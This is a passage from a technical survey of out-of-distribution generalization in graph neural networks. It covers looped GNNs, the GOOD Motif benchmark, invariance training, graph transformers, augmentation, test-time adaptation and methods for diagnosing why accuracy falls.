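With $r = 10$ and $k = 5$, this is 0.48, so almost half of the variation is out of reach.

A looped GNN uses the same layer at every step, so it can run for more steps on larger graphs. Wittig and colleagues tried a small version of this. They applied their trained two-layer network twice to carry out four rounds of Bellman–Ford, with an error of 0.004 to 0.005.

Wang and colleagues tested looping on a larger scale. The target is computed by repeatedly averaging over neighbours and mixing in the original input. They pretrained on graphs of 100 to 200 nodes and tested on graphs of 1,000 to 20,000 nodes, keeping the average degree constant. In three of the four versions of the task, the required number of steps grows with the size of the graph.

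The result depended on what the network was trained to produce at each step. When training compared every step with the final answer, the best number of steps on large graphs stayed at the training depth, and more steps increased the error. When training compared step $k$ with the true result after $k$ steps, the best number grew with the task. Both networks could have learned the correct update, but training on the final answer did not favour an update that still works when repeated further.

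Even with the better training, extra steps stopped helping beyond about 2.5 times the training depth in the version where the task needed 50 steps on the largest graphs. Each step adds a small error, while the gain from one more step keeps shrinking. Wang and colleagues also chose the number of steps using validation graphs of each test size, so the method needed some labelled large graphs.

Supervising the intermediate steps does not always help. *SALSA-CLRS* (2023), an earlier benchmark, gives results for networks trained with and without "hints", which are the intermediate states of the algorithm. On one task, a network called PGN scored 99.6% without hints and 99.3% with them on random graphs of 16 nodes. At 1,600 nodes, it scored 92.2% without hints and 84.5% with them. On small-world graphs of 1,600 nodes, which have many short-range links and a few long-range ones, it scored 72.5%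 without hints and 52.4% with them. A network trained to copy an algorithm's steps on small graphs therefore may not learn an update that stays accurate over many steps.

Wang and colleagues also applied looping to chip placement, where the model predicts the position of each component. They pretrained the models on designs of up to 500 components, adapted them on designs of 500 to 1,000, and tested them on designs of up to 2,800. On the largest designs, the error was 7.54 for a fixed-depth network and 5.30 for a looped one. On real circuits, it was 6.78 and 6.01 respectively. The labels in this task are reference placements rather than the output of a fixed rule. The looped network ran two steps on designs of every size, so its advantage cannot come from running longer on larger chips.

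### Measuring influence in flow networks

Kempinski and Kachman (2025), in *Going with the Flow*, trained GNNs on an answer that depends on the whole graph. In their networks, each link has a capacity and belongs to one of $m$ agents. A coalition $C$ of agents has a value $v(C)$, the maximum flow from a source to a sink using only its members' links. An agent's Banzhaf value is the average amount it adds to a coalition:

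$$\beta_j = \frac{1}{2^{m-1}}\sum_{C \text{ without } j}\big[v(C \cup \{j\}) - v(C)\big]$$

Suppose agents 1 and 2 each own one of two consecutive links from source to sink, and agent 3 owns a direct link, all with capacity 2. Agent 3 always adds 2 to the maximum flow, so its Banzhaf value is 2. Agents 1 and 2 each add 2 only when the other is present, which is true in half of the possible coalitions of the other agents, so each has a Banzhaf value of 1. Scaled to sum to 1, the values are 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2.

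Kempinski and Kachman generated random graphs with 20, 50 or 100 nodes, 5, 10 or 20 agents, and link probabilities from 0.5 to 1. Each combination had 200,000 graphs. They computed exact values for 5 and 10 agents and estimated those for 20 agents from 10,000 random coalitions.

All three architectures did best on graphs of the size they trained on. Transfer from small graphs to large ones worked better than the reverse, although models trained on 20-node graphs did worse on 100-node graphs than models trained on 50-node graphs. Kempinski and Kachman conclude that models learn patterns from small graphs that also apply to larger ones.

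The labels may explain part of this asymmetry. With a link probability of 0.5, the source has about 10 outgoing links in a 20-node graph and about 50 in a 100-node graph. When the generator divides links at random among five agents, the shares tend to be more equal with 50 links than with 10. The correct values should therefore be closer to 1/5 in large graphs, where a model could have a low error just by predicting nearly equal shares. Training on large graphs would give a model little variation to learn from, so it would do badly on small graphs, where the values differ more. Dividing each error by the error of always predicting equal shares would show how much of the asymmetry remains.

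The direction was reversed for the number of agents. Models trained with 20 agents did well with fewer, while models trained with 5 failed with more. Kempinski and Kachman suggest that larger groups expose a model to a wider range of coalitions. But they acknowledge that they also filled the unused agent positions with zeros. A model trained with 5 agents never received a nonzero input in the other 15 positions, so it could not learn what those inputs mean.

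Transfer between graph densities was also asymmetric. Models trained on complete graphs failed on sparser ones, while two of the three architectures transferred well from sparser graphs to complete ones. Kempinski and Kachman explain this by saying that every node in a complete graph links directly to both the source and the sink, so the flow needs only short routes. This can be only part of the reason, because a coalition can use only its own members' links, and those rarely form a complete graph.

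## Whether other architectures and training methods reduce the loss

Remedies for the accuracy drop change the model, the training objective or the data. On the node and link splits of real networks, most of them did little better than empirical risk minimisation (ERM). But those splits change several things at once, so it is hard to tell which change a remedy failed to handle. The Motif task, part of the GOOD benchmark by Gui and colleagues, changes one known part of each graph without changing the part that determines the label.

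### The Motif task

GOOD dates from 2022 and has 11 datasets. Gui and colleagues split each dataset by one or two properties, 17 in all. For each property they made a covariate shift, a concept shift and an unshifted version, which gives 51 splits. Bazhenov and colleagues object that such clean shifts are possible only with synthetic graphs or added synthetic features. Motif is synthetic, so its shifts are clean, but results on it may not carry over to real graphs.

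Each Motif graph joins a base (a wheel, tree, ladder, star or path) to a motif (a house, cycle or crane), and the label is the motif. In the six-node graph, the triangle would correspond to the motif and the tail to the base. With three labels, random guessing scores about 33%.

In the base split, models train on graphs whose bases are wheels, trees and ladders, and are validated on stars and tested on paths. In the size split, they train on graphs with small bases and are tested on graphs with the largest. In both covariate splits, the base gives no information about the label. In the concept version of the base split, 95% to 99% of the training graphs with a given motif have the same base. Houses, for example, nearly always come with wheels. The test graphs don't have this pairing. The table gives Gui and colleagues' results for GIN, trained by ERM and selected on ID validation data.

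| Split | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, covariate | 92.6% | 70.0% | 22.6 |
| Size, covariate | 92.3% | 51.3% | 41.0 |
| Base, concept | 92.0% | 80.9% | 11.2 |
| Size, concept | 91.7% | 69.4% | 22.3 |

A network that recognised the motif in any surroundings would have no drop in any row, but a network can also have a drop without using the base as evidence. In the covariate splits, the network had no reason to use the base, yet the drops are about twice as large as in the concept splits. This is probably because the readout combines vectors from the whole graph, so an unfamiliar base can push the result outside the range that the classifier was trained on. In the concept split by base, a network that relied entirely on the pairing would score about 33%, so GIN, which scored 80.9%, mostly used the motif.

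### What invariance training penalises

The groups of training data that invariance training compares are called environments. In Motif's base split, each type of base is one environment. Let $R_e(\theta)$ be the average loss in environment $e$ of a network $f_\theta$ with weights $\theta$, and let $\bar R(\theta)$ be the mean of these losses. ERM minimises $\bar R(\theta)$ when the environments are equally large. The three most common alternatives minimise

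$$\text{IRM:}\quad \bar R(\theta) + \lambda \sum_e \Big\|\nabla_{w}\, R_e(w \cdot f_\theta)\big|_{w=1}\Big\|^2$$

$$\text{VREx:}\quad \bar R(\theta) + \beta\, \mathrm{Var}_e\big[R_e(\theta)\big]$$

$$\text{GroupDRO:}\quad \max_e R_e(\theta)$$

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) penalises features for which the best final classifier differs between environments. Its usual practical version multiplies the network's outputs by a number $w$ and penalises the network if changing $w$ from 1 would reduce the loss in any environment. Variance risk extrapolation (VREx) penalises differences in loss between environments. Group distributionally robust optimisation (GroupDRO) minimises the loss in whichever environment has the highest loss.

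Suppose one network has a loss of 0.2 on wheels and 0.4 on ladders, and another has 0.35 on both. The uneven network scores better under ERM because its mean loss is only 0.30. The even network scores better under GroupDRO because its highest loss is 0.35 rather than 0.4. It also scores better under VREx with $\beta = 10$, since the variance of 0.01 raises the uneven network's score to 0.40. IRM might still penalise the even network, for instance if that network were overconfident on wheels and underconfident on ladders.

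On Motif's covariate splits, these penalties can do little to favour a network that recognises the motifs anywhere over one that recognises them only on wheels, trees and ladders, because both can have equal losses on all three. The results fit this. With models selected on OOD validation data, ERM scored 68.7% on new bases, IRM 70.7%, VREx 71.5% and GroupDRO 68.2%, while runs of the same method typically differed by 2 to 3 points. On larger graphs, all four scored between 51.4% and 52.7%.

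Of the 34 shifted splits in GOOD, GroupDRO was best on eight, VREx on seven and IRM on three. Some methods helped with only one kind of shift. DIR, for example, tries to find the part of a graph that determines the label. On HIV molecules split by size, it raised the score from 63.3% to 72.6% on the concept split but lowered it from 59.9% to 57.1% on the covariate split.

### Attention across the whole graph

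A graph transformer lets every node receive information from every other node in a single layer. In a simple form, node $i$ gets the new vector

$$h_i' = \sum_{j \in G} a_{ij}\,V h_j, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i^\top k_j)}{\sum_{l \in G}\exp(q_i^\top k_l)}$$

where the vectors $q_i$ and $k_j$ and the matrix $V$ come from learned transformations. The links do not appear in this formula. A network that uses only attention therefore depends on positional encodings for its information about structure. GPS, the hybrid that did well on the GraphUniverse tasks, runs message passing and attention side by side in each layer, adds their outputs and passes the sum through a small network.

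Attention could help with larger graphs by keeping most of the weight on the motif as the base grows. A plain mean over all nodes gives a five-node motif 25% of the weight in a graph of 20 nodes but 2.5% in a graph of 200. If attention gives each motif node a score 5 higher than each base node's, the motif receives 98% of the weight in the small graph and 79% in the large one.

Niv and Rabin tested this idea in June 2025 in *Exploring Graph-Transformer Out-of-Distribution Generalization Abilities*. They compared GPS and a pure attention network (MHA) with vGIN, a version of GIN that adds a virtual node linked to all the others. The three had similar numbers of weights, and all used a mean as the readout. The tasks were the two covariate splits of Motif and two other GOOD datasets:

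- SST2 asks whether a sentence is positive or negative, given its grammar tree. According to *Score-based Conditional Out-of-Distribution Augmentation for Graph Covariate Shift* (2024), the training trees have 1 to 7 nodes and the test trees 15 to 56.
- CMNIST asks for the digit in an image that has been turned into a graph. Its test digits have a new colour, so this is a shift in features, not structure.

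The table gives accuracy on ID graphs, then on OOD graphs, with the drop in brackets. All models used ERM and ID validation data, and each figure is an average of four runs.

| Task | vGIN | MHA | GPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motif, new base | 92.9 → 47.2 (45.7) | 93.6 → 92.5 (1.1) | 93.5 → 92.2 (1.4) |
| Motif, larger graphs | 90.9 → 37.2 (53.7) | 93.0 → 88.3 (4.6) | 93.0 → 84.2 (8.7) |
| SST2, longer sentences | 89.8 → 69.6 (20.3) | 86.2 → 78.2 (8.0) | 86.6 → 80.9 (5.7) |
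| CMNIST, new colour | 78.8 → 28.7 (50.1) | 46.4 → 23.4 (23.0) | 89.3 → 87.0 (2.3) |

The networks with attention lost almost no accuracy on Motif graphs with new bases. On larger Motif graphs, the pure-attention network beat the hybrid under all seven training methods in the study, reaching 89.7% with GroupDRO. It did badly on CMNIST, where its accuracy dropped less than half as much as vGIN's, but only because its ID accuracy was already low.

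Training method mattered less than architecture. Across the seven methods, vGIN's accuracy drop on Motif ranged from 34 to 52 points for new bases and from 39 to 59 points for larger graphs. CORAL helped vGIN most on larger graphs, raising its OOD accuracy from 37.2% to 54.2%, but this was still 30 points below GPS with ERM. All six alternatives to ERM lowered GPS's OOD accuracy on larger graphs; VREx, for example, lowered it from 84.2% to 65.1%.

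But the comparison overstates the advantage of attention. Gui and colleagues left out the virtual node on Motif because it interfered with training, and their plain GIN scored 70.0% on new bases and 51.3% on larger graphs, far more than vGIN. Pure attention still leads plain GIN by 22 and 37 points. On SST2, Gui and colleagues' vGIN scored 77.8%, which reduces GPS's lead from 11 points to 3. GPS also had ten layers on Motif, while vGIN had four.

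Positional encodings could explain much of the remaining lead. Niv and Rabin describe them for MHA and GPS but not for vGIN. The encodings are random-walk return probabilities, as in the GraphUniverse experiments, here for the first five steps. They depend on whether a node is in a triangle, so they help to identify a house, which is a square with a triangular roof. A distant base barely affects them.

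Attention also fails under some structural shifts. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (2025) describes two-layer transformers trained on random 20-node graphs to predict which pairs of nodes are connected by a path. They classified every pair correctly in almost all new graphs of this kind, but in almost none of the graphs made of two separate ten-node chains or two separate ten-node cliques. Adding layers did not help. Graph size cannot be the cause, because these graphs also have 20 nodes. Long paths cannot explain the failure on cliques, because all connected nodes there are directly linked.

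### Attention over neighbours and decoupled designs

*Investigating Out-of-Distribution Generalization of GNNs* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2024) is an earlier comparison that made less radical changes to message passing. It altered one part of a GCN at a time and tested the results on 11 of GOOD's node splits. A graph attention network (GAT) replaces the GCN's fixed weights with learned ones but still uses only a node's neighbours. A GCN alternates between spreading vectors along links and transforming them with learned weights. Decoupled designs separate these two steps, with SGC spreading first and APPNP transforming first. APPNP also mixes each node's original vector back in at every step, so the study tested it with and without this mixing.

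GAT beat the GCN on 10 of the 11 splits, and APPNP without mixing beat the GCN on 9. The splits by degree are the most relevant to structure. The table gives OOD accuracy in percent, with the drop in brackets.

| Model | Cora, covariate | arXiv, covariate | Cora, concept | arXiv, concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 56.1 (18.3) | 59.1 (19.0) | 62.5 (7.1) | 60.1 (16.4) |
| GAT | 56.1 (18.0) | 59.3 (18.8) | 63.9 (4.8) | 63.1 (12.0) |
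| SGC | 55.4 (18.5) | 59.7 (18.1) | 62.4 (6.8) | 56.7 (20.3) |
| APPNP without mixing | 56.1 (17.8) | 59.3 (18.7) | 64.1 (4.9) | 65.4 (9.9) |
| APPNP with mixing | 58.3 (17.2) | 55.4 (22.1) | 64.8 (5.6) | 64.3 (9.5) |

GAT gained at most 0.3 points on the covariate splits. This is surprising because its weights add up to 1 at every node, so hubs do not get larger totals, as they tend to in a GCN. Changing the scale of the sum is evidently not enough to make low-degree and high-degree nodes equally easy to classify. GAT gained more on the concept splits, up to 5.3 points on arXiv.

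Removing the GCN's final linear layer also improved OOD performance on 8 of the 11 splits. Guo and colleagues then built DGAT, which combines neighbour attention with a decoupled design and has no final linear layer. It had the best OOD accuracy of seven architectures on 9 of the 11 splits. On the four splits by degree, it beat a GCN without the final layer by 1.2 to 3.4 points, but it still lost 15.0 points on Cora's covariate split and 17.6 on arXiv's.

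### Splicing training graphs together

Instead of changing the network, Li, Gui and colleagues (2024), in *Graph Structure Extrapolation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, create new training graphs. Their method, G-Splice, which they first released in 2023, works in three steps:

1. It compares training graphs with the same label but different environments and looks for the part they share. In Motif, this should be the motif. Graphs with the same environment but different labels reveal the base in the same way.
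2. It trains a generator to propose links that can join separate pieces into one graph.
3. It makes new graphs from a motif alone, from a motif and several bases, or from several whole graphs. If it joins a house graph to a cycle graph, the new label is half house and half cycle.

G-Splice raised accuracy on larger Motif graphs from 51.7% to 86.5%, while none of the 16 alternatives to ERM in the comparison exceeded 54.5%. On new bases, it raised accuracy from 68.7% to 79.9%, but with a standard deviation of 13 points over three runs. Adding a VREx-like penalty across the old and new environments together gave 85.1% on larger graphs and 84.0% on new bases. Augmentation that didn't target a specific shift was unreliable. For example, DropEdge cut accuracy on new bases to 37.7%, perhaps because deleting random links can destroy the motif.

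The gains on real data were smaller. With the penalty, G-Splice improved ROC-AUC on HIV molecules by 5.6 points for the size split and 3.7 for the scaffold split, and accuracy on SST2 by 1.0 point. Real molecules may not divide neatly into a part that determines the label and a part that does not.

G-Splice needs environment labels. Xia, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Invariant Representations of Graph Neural Networks via Cluster Generalization*, do without them by finding clusters in the training graph. During training, they move some node vectors from one cluster to another, replacing the old cluster's mean and spread with the new cluster's. They tested the method by adding 50% or 75% more random links to three citation networks. It improved a GCN in all six tests, but only by 0.7 to 2.2 points.

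### Adapting to the test graph

*Structural Alignment Improves Graph Test-Time Adaptation* (Hsu, Liu and colleagues, 2025; presented at the AISTATS conference in May 2026) describes a method called test-time structural alignment (TSA). TSA needs the unlabelled test graph, including its links and node features, before it makes its final predictions. It also needs a small table from the training graph that records how often a node of class $i$ has a neighbour of class $j$, but not the training graph itself.

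TSA first uses the trained model to guess the test labels. From these guesses it estimates the same table for the test graph, then weights each message from a node of class $j$ to a node of class $i$ by

$$\gamma_{ij} = \frac{P^{\text{train}}(\text{neighbour is } j \mid \text{node is } i)}{P^{\text{test}}(\text{neighbour is } j \mid \text{node is } i)}$$

Suppose that 80% of the neighbours of class A nodes belong to class A in training, but only 50% do in the test graph. TSA then gives messages between class A nodes a weight of 1.6, and messages to them from class B nodes a weight of 0.4. A class A node with five neighbours of each class receives totals of 8 and 2, the same proportions as in training. Because wrong guesses about a node's class would produce wrong weights, TSA applies the weights only where the model is confident about both nodes. It also adjusts how much each node relies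 on its neighbours, based on its degree, and combines these steps with an existing method for correcting the final classifier.

On generated graphs where the mix of neighbours changed strongly between training and test, ERM scored 61.1%. T3A, a correction that compares each test node with typical examples of each class, scored 59.8% alone and 81.1% when combined with TSA, a structural correction. TSA often contributed much less on real graphs. In one test, models trained on citation networks of papers from the United States or China were adapted to networks from other countries. Over the ten transfers, T3A alone improved on ERM by an average of 14.3 points, and TSA added another 1.1.

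The structural part helped more with data from particle collisions. When the number of background collisions rose from 30 to 140, the F1 score was 19.4 for ERM, 30.3 for T3A and 37.3 for T3A combined with the structural part. Adaptation can also make results much worse. When the number fell from 140 to 30, TENT, which makes the model more confident in its predictions, cut the F1 score from 57.5 to 0.04, and TSA raised it only to 6.1.

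*T3R* (Truong and Lazovik, 2026) updates nearly all of a network's weights on unlabelled test data. It reports a relative improvement of at least 9.37% over no adaptation on classification tasks that transfer between domains.

### Better learning or information about the shift

Gui and colleagues argue that we cannot expect models to solve unknown shifts, so training should convey what kind of shift to expect. Such information can help a lot even when the training method stays the same. On the concept split of HIV molecules by size, ERM scored 44.8% when Gui and colleagues selected the model on ID validation data and 63.3% when they selected it on OOD validation data.

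Most of G-Splice's gain on Motif probably comes from this kind of information. Environment labels indicate which part of the graph should vary, and Li and colleagues use OOD validation data to choose how many pieces to join. Splicing then adds larger graphs to the training set, which makes the shift smaller. Environment labels alone do not produce the gain, since IRM, VREx and GroupDRO also had them and hardly improved on ERM. Environment labels remain common in recent work. For example, *Implicit Feature Reweighting for Label-Free Graph Generalization* (2026) trains its network without class labels but still uses Motif's environment labels.

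TSA needs the test graph to calculate its weights, so its gain depends on information about the shift. This requirement is reasonable if the complete test graph is available before predictions are due, as it might be for a citation network. However, TSA does not make the original model better at handling the next unfamiliar graph.

Niv and Rabin's results are the best evidence that better learning can reduce the loss. Their attention networks lost about 1 point on new bases when trained with ERM, without environment labels, added graphs or OOD validation data. This contradicts the idea that training must always provide information about the shift. The design may still have provided some, since they chose five steps over ten for the positional encodings after finding five more robust. If they judged robustness on OOD graphs, the choice was partly fitted to the test. Training a plain GIN with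 the same encodings would show how much of the improvement comes from attention and how much from the encodings, which describe each node's surroundings in a form that the new base leaves almost unchanged.

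## Finding out why accuracy falls

Part of an accuracy drop can come from the model's lack of experience with the test structure, and part from differences between the ID and OOD items that would affect any model. There are five main explanations, and several can be true at once:

- The test items contain unfamiliar structure, such as d-patterns absent from training. Most structural splits aim to test this.
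- The test items are harder, even for a model trained on similar ones. Nodes with few links are often an example.
- The relation between structure and label has changed. Neighbours might usually share a node's label in the training region but not in the test region.
- The class balance has changed, and the model is worse at the class that has become more common.
- Another property has changed along with the splitting property. The high-entropy formulas in StructureSAT, for instance, may simply be larger.

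### A reference model for the test items

Suppose a model trained on dense nodes scores 90% on ID nodes, which are also dense, and 75% on OOD nodes, which are sparse. A reference model with the same design, trained on other sparse nodes, scores 78% on the same OOD nodes. The drop of 15 points then divides into two parts:

$$90 - 75 = \underbrace{(90 - 78)}_{\text{difficulty}} + \underbrace{(78 - 75)}_{\text{change of structure}}$$

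Accuracy is still 12 points lower on sparse nodes after training on sparse nodes, so only 3 points of the 15-point drop reflect the change of structure between training and test. A remedy for the shift could be expected to recover about those 3 points.

Dong and Qin's spanning-tree experiments are among the few that allow this calculation, because they include a network trained on graphs of the test size. The network trained on smaller graphs lost 83 points in its best run, and difficulty accounts for only about 6 of them.

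The reference model needs as many training items as the original model. With fewer, it might score 78% only because it had less data, which would make the sparse nodes look harder than they are. Akula and colleagues matched training sizes for this reason when they compared scaffold splits with random ones.

Running the split in both directions gives a further check. Suppose the reference model scores 85% on the dense nodes. The drop for the reverse split is then 78 − 85 = −7 points, of which −12 come from difficulty and 5 from the change of structure. Difficulty has the same size but opposite sign in the two directions, so averaging the two drops cancels it. The average of 15 and −7 is 4, which is also the average of the two structural parts, 3 and 5.

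Even the 3 points may not come from unfamiliar structure. The reference model has also learned the sparse nodes' class balance and any difference in how their links relate to their labels. To separate these effects, researchers can give each class the same weight in both test sets and hold related properties constant, as Yehudai and colleagues did when they kept the average degree fixed while graphs grew. They can also test a network that ignores links. If it loses as much accuracy as the GNN, unfamiliar links are unlikely to be the main cause.

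### Dividing the loss of a single model

Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, divide a rise in error without training a reference model. Let $P$ be the training distribution and $Q$ the test distribution, and let $R_P(x)$ and $R_Q(x)$ be the model's average loss on inputs $x$ under each. They define a shared distribution $S$ of inputs that are common in both, and write the rise in loss as

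$$\big(\mathbb{E}_S[R_P] - \mathbb{E}_P[R_P]\big) + \mathbb{E}_S[R_Q - R_P] + \big(\mathbb{E}_Q[R_Q] - \mathbb{E}_S[R_Q]\big)$$

The first term is large if the test data contain more of the familiar inputs on which the model already did poorly. The middle term compares the same inputs under both distributions, so it measures how the relation between inputs and labels changed. The last term covers inputs rare or absent in training. To estimate $S$, Cai and colleagues train a classifier to tell training inputs from test inputs, and give the most weight to those it cannot confidently assign to either set.

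This method is hard to apply to structural splits. If the description of a node includes the splitting property, a clean cut leaves the training and test sets with no inputs in common, so $S$ does not exist. The method also works with other descriptions, such as the model's own vectors or the labels alone, but the choice affects the result. In the six-node graph, a two-layer GNN gives A and D the same vector although only A belongs to a triangle. The method would count this difference as a changed relation if it used the vectors, and as unseen input if it used clustering coefficients. The last term also does not separate unfamiliar inputs from inputs that are hard for every model, so a reference model is still useful.

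### Nodes unlike the majority

In *Demystifying Structural Disparity in Graph Neural Networks*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2023) mainly study changes in the relation between links and labels. They measure each node's homophily, the share of its neighbours with the same label. Most nodes in a citation network have a homophily above 0.5, but most nodes have low homophily in some other networks, such as Chameleon and Squirrel, which consist of linked Wikipedia pages.

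Their theory shows how averaging over neighbours can mislead a classifier. Suppose nodes of class 1 have an average feature of +1 and nodes of class 2 have −1. A class 1 node has a neighbourhood average of 0.6 if 80% of its neighbours are class 1, but −0.6 if only 20% are. A typical class 2 node in a homophilic graph also has −0.6. A model that learned from the majority of nodes would therefore put the unusual class 1 node in class 2, even though its own feature suggests class 1.

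Mao and colleagues also prove an upper limit on a GNN's error for a group $m$ of test nodes. Apart from terms that shrink as the number of training nodes grows, the limit exceeds the training error by an amount of order

$$\frac{K\rho}{\sqrt{2\pi}\,\sigma}\big(\epsilon_m + |h_{\text{tr}} - h_m|\,\rho\big)$$

where $K$ is the number of classes, $\rho$ the distance between the classes' average features and $\sigma$ the spread of the averaged features. $\epsilon_m$ is the largest distance from a test node in the group to its nearest training node, measured after averaging over neighbours, and $h_{\text{tr}}$ and $h_m$ are the homophily of the training nodes and of the group. Error can therefore rise because the averaged features are unfamiliar or because the homophily is different. The proof assumes a single step of averaging and the same degree distribution in every group, and an upper limit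 does not guarantee that the error will actually be high.

The measured accuracies mostly fit this explanation. On PubMed and arXiv, networks without message passing did better than a GCN on nodes with homophily below 0.4, and worse on homophilic nodes. On Chameleon and Squirrel, the pattern was usually reversed. Mao and colleagues also added links between nodes of different classes in the citation network Cora, either only among test nodes or only among training nodes, and retrained the GCN each time. Accuracy fell in both cases. When only the training nodes gained links, the test nodes kept the same neighbours, so the fall cannot be due to harder test nodes. However, the extra links may have made the training data less useful.

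Next they built a split that trains on majority nodes and tests on minority nodes. The table compares it with a random split of the same sizes. The last two columns give the maximum mean discrepancy between the training and test nodes' vectors in the GCN's final hidden layer. This distance is near 0 when the two sets of vectors have the same distribution.

| Network | GCN, random split | GCN, minority test | No message passing, minority test | Distance, random split | Distance, minority test |
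|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 87.5% | 51.1% | 51.1% | 0.610 | 0.597 |
| CiteSeer | 77.3% | 43.7% | 45.3% | 0.600 | 0.598 |
| PubMed | 89.2% | 51.0% | 68.4% | 0.050 | 0.442 |
| arXiv | 73.0% | 34.9% | 33.2% | 0.276 | 0.420 |
| Chameleon | 75.1% | 43.4% | 34.8% | 0.882 | 0.854 |
| Squirrel | 58.1% | 32.1% | 24.6% | 0.92 | 0.92 |

The GCN scored 26 to 38 points lower on the minority test. Mao and colleagues found no significant change in distance except on PubMed, and concluded that concept shift, not covariate shift, was the main cause of the drop. Their conclusion is convincing for four of the networks, where the distances are almost identical. But on arXiv the distance rose by half, so covariate shift may have contributed there.

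"Concept shift" covers two different situations here. The minority nodes' neighbours might indicate the wrong class, as in the theory, or they might give little information about any class. Both change how labels depend on the vectors, but better training could correct only the errors caused by the first.

The homophily split also makes the test nodes harder to classify. Unlike splits by size or density, it uses the labels, and choosing nodes whose labels differ from their neighbours' is partly a way of choosing difficult nodes. The network without message passing gives some idea of how much this matters. It doesn't use links, so they can't cause its errors, yet on arXiv it scored 54% on the usual split and 33% on the minority test. On PubMed, it beat the GCN by 17 points on the minority test, which is good evidence that using the links lowered the GCN's accuracy there.

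Splits made for other purposes can also contain hidden differences in homophily. In Facebook-100, a set of social networks used to test OOD methods, Mao and colleagues found that homophily differed by an average of 0.36 between the training and test data. They suggest that this difference could be the main reason accuracy falls on Facebook-100, and note that existing OOD methods improved accuracy there by only 0.12% on average.

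### Rare nodes or mixed neighbourhoods

*The Heterophilic Graph Learning Handbook* (2024) repeats the finding that GNNs do well on nodes that follow the majority pattern and poorly on those that follow the minority one. But in a homophilic network, nodes with low homophily are rare and also linked mostly to nodes of other classes, and either property could make them hard to classify. Ness, Ikhwantri and Marijan (2026), in *Disentangling Homophily and Rarity*, separated the two by including networks where high homophily is the rare pattern. They registered their analysis plan in advance and ran each of seven models 30 times per network.

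The table gives macro-F1 (the average F1 over classes) on all test nodes minus macro-F1 on the rare group, in points. Ness and colleagues reweighted the rare group to match the class balance of the whole test set. A positive number means the rare nodes were harder to classify.

| Network | Homophily of the rare group | GCN | No message passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| PubMed | Low | 36.4 | 19.7 |
| arXiv | Low | 35.0 | 10.6 |
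| Roman-empire | High | −9.6 | −2.2 |
| Amazon-ratings | High | −50.9 | −18.5 |
| arxiv-year | High | 6.1 | 1.5 |

The numbers are not all positive, as they would be if rarity were the cause. The GCN did far better on the rare homophilic nodes of Amazon-ratings than on the rest. Results on Roman-empire depended on the architecture, with GraphSAGE doing 10.6 points worse on the rare nodes. The gaps on arxiv-year were small. Ness and colleagues conclude that nodes with low homophily tend to be harder whether they are rare or common. This is hard to reconcile with Mao and colleagues' report that networks without message passing beat a GCN on the homophilic nodes of Amazon-ratings, though the GCNs in the two studies had different designs.

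On PubMed, a network that ignores links had a gap more than half as large as the GCN's (last column), so many of these nodes must have features that are hard to classify.

Ness and colleagues then rewired the links around nodes without changing their degrees, and ran the already trained GCN and GraphSAGE models on the new graphs. Greater homophily improved performance in every case, even where homophilic nodes were rare. The models and the nodes' own features stayed the same, so this is direct evidence that the mix of neighbours affects performance.

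To test whether message passing had destroyed the information needed to classify the rare nodes, they also froze the message-passing layers and retrained only the layers after them, with more weight on groups that had a high loss. For GraphSAGE on PubMed, this raised macro-F1 on the rare nodes by 15.6 points. Retraining the whole network raised it by 16.2 points, and retraining only the final linear layer raised it by 11.6. For the GCN, the same three gains were 10.8, 12.2 and 2.5 points. Much of the information was therefore still in the vectors produced by message passing, and the original classifier had not made good use of it.

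The improvement usually came with lower accuracy on the other nodes, and the retraining needed the true labels to calculate each node's homophily. The training sets also included some rare nodes, unlike the one in Mao and colleagues' split, so these experiments do not show that a classifier could be corrected without such examples.

### Edits with a known effect on the answer

A small accuracy drop can also have two explanations: the model may have learned which parts of a graph matter, or it may be insensitive to a kind of change that happens not to matter in the test. Dong and Qin distinguished between these explanations by editing graphs in ways that provably keep or change the minimum spanning tree.

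The six-node graph can illustrate all three of their edits. Edges A-B, B-C and A-C have weights 1, 2 and 3 as before, D-E has weight 5, and E-F has weight 4.

1. Attach a new group of nodes to F by a single link. No cycle passes through that link, so every original link keeps its place in or out of the tree.
2. Attach a linked pair of new nodes, X and Y, by the links D-X and F-Y, with all three new links weighing less than 4. This closes a cycle through D, E, F, Y and X. D-E is the heaviest link on it and leaves the tree.
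3. Lower the weight of A-C from 3 to 1.5. A-C then enters the tree, and B-C leaves it.

Dong and Qin trained a graph transformer to give the same predictions before and after single-link attachments. They rewarded matching predictions in one version and matching internal vectors in another. In a third, they only added the edited graphs to the training set with their correct labels. The table shows averages over three runs on 16-node graphs with 16 attached nodes. The first column of numbers shows how often the model wrongly changed at least one prediction after a single-link attachment. The other two show how often it changed its prediction for an affected link after answer-changing edits.

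| Training | Wrong changes | Response to two-link attachment | Response to weight change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.91% | 97.6% | 99.5% |
| Edited graphs added | 0.94% | 76.9% | 99.6% |
| Matching predictions, strong | 0.52% | 66.0% | 99.5% |
| Matching vectors, weak | 2.02% | 79.0% | 99.5% |

The trained versions became much less responsive to attachments that do change the answer. No attachment in training changed the answer, so the models could easily satisfy the training objective by ignoring attachments. Checking only accuracy, wrong changes and the response to weight changes would miss this problem, because all the trained versions look better than the ordinarily trained model on those measures. Accuracy on unedited graphs hardly moved.

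This trade-off is not inherent in the task. Dong and Qin ran the ordinary model separately on each block, a part of the graph that stays connected when any one node is removed. Wrong changes fell to zero, while the response to two-link attachments was 98.1%. This solution relies on knowing that a spanning tree can be computed block by block, and most tasks cannot be computed this way.

The edits also help show why a model fails. For one trained model with attention across the whole graph, attaching 64 nodes to a 64-node graph by one link caused wrong changes in 75.7% of cases. Adding the same nodes without a link caused them in 75.8%, so the presence of extra nodes was enough to disturb the model. A message-passing network cannot receive anything from unconnected nodes, and it made no wrong changes when they were added to smaller graphs. With a link, it made wrong changes in about 6% of the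 graphs it had solved.

The two answer-changing edits are harder to compare, because the two-link attachments used unusually light links and Dong and Qin kept only the attachments that changed the tree. Either choice may have contributed to the lower response. Still, a test of invariance should include answer-changing edits of the same general kind as the harmless ones used in training.

### Explanations and OOD accuracy

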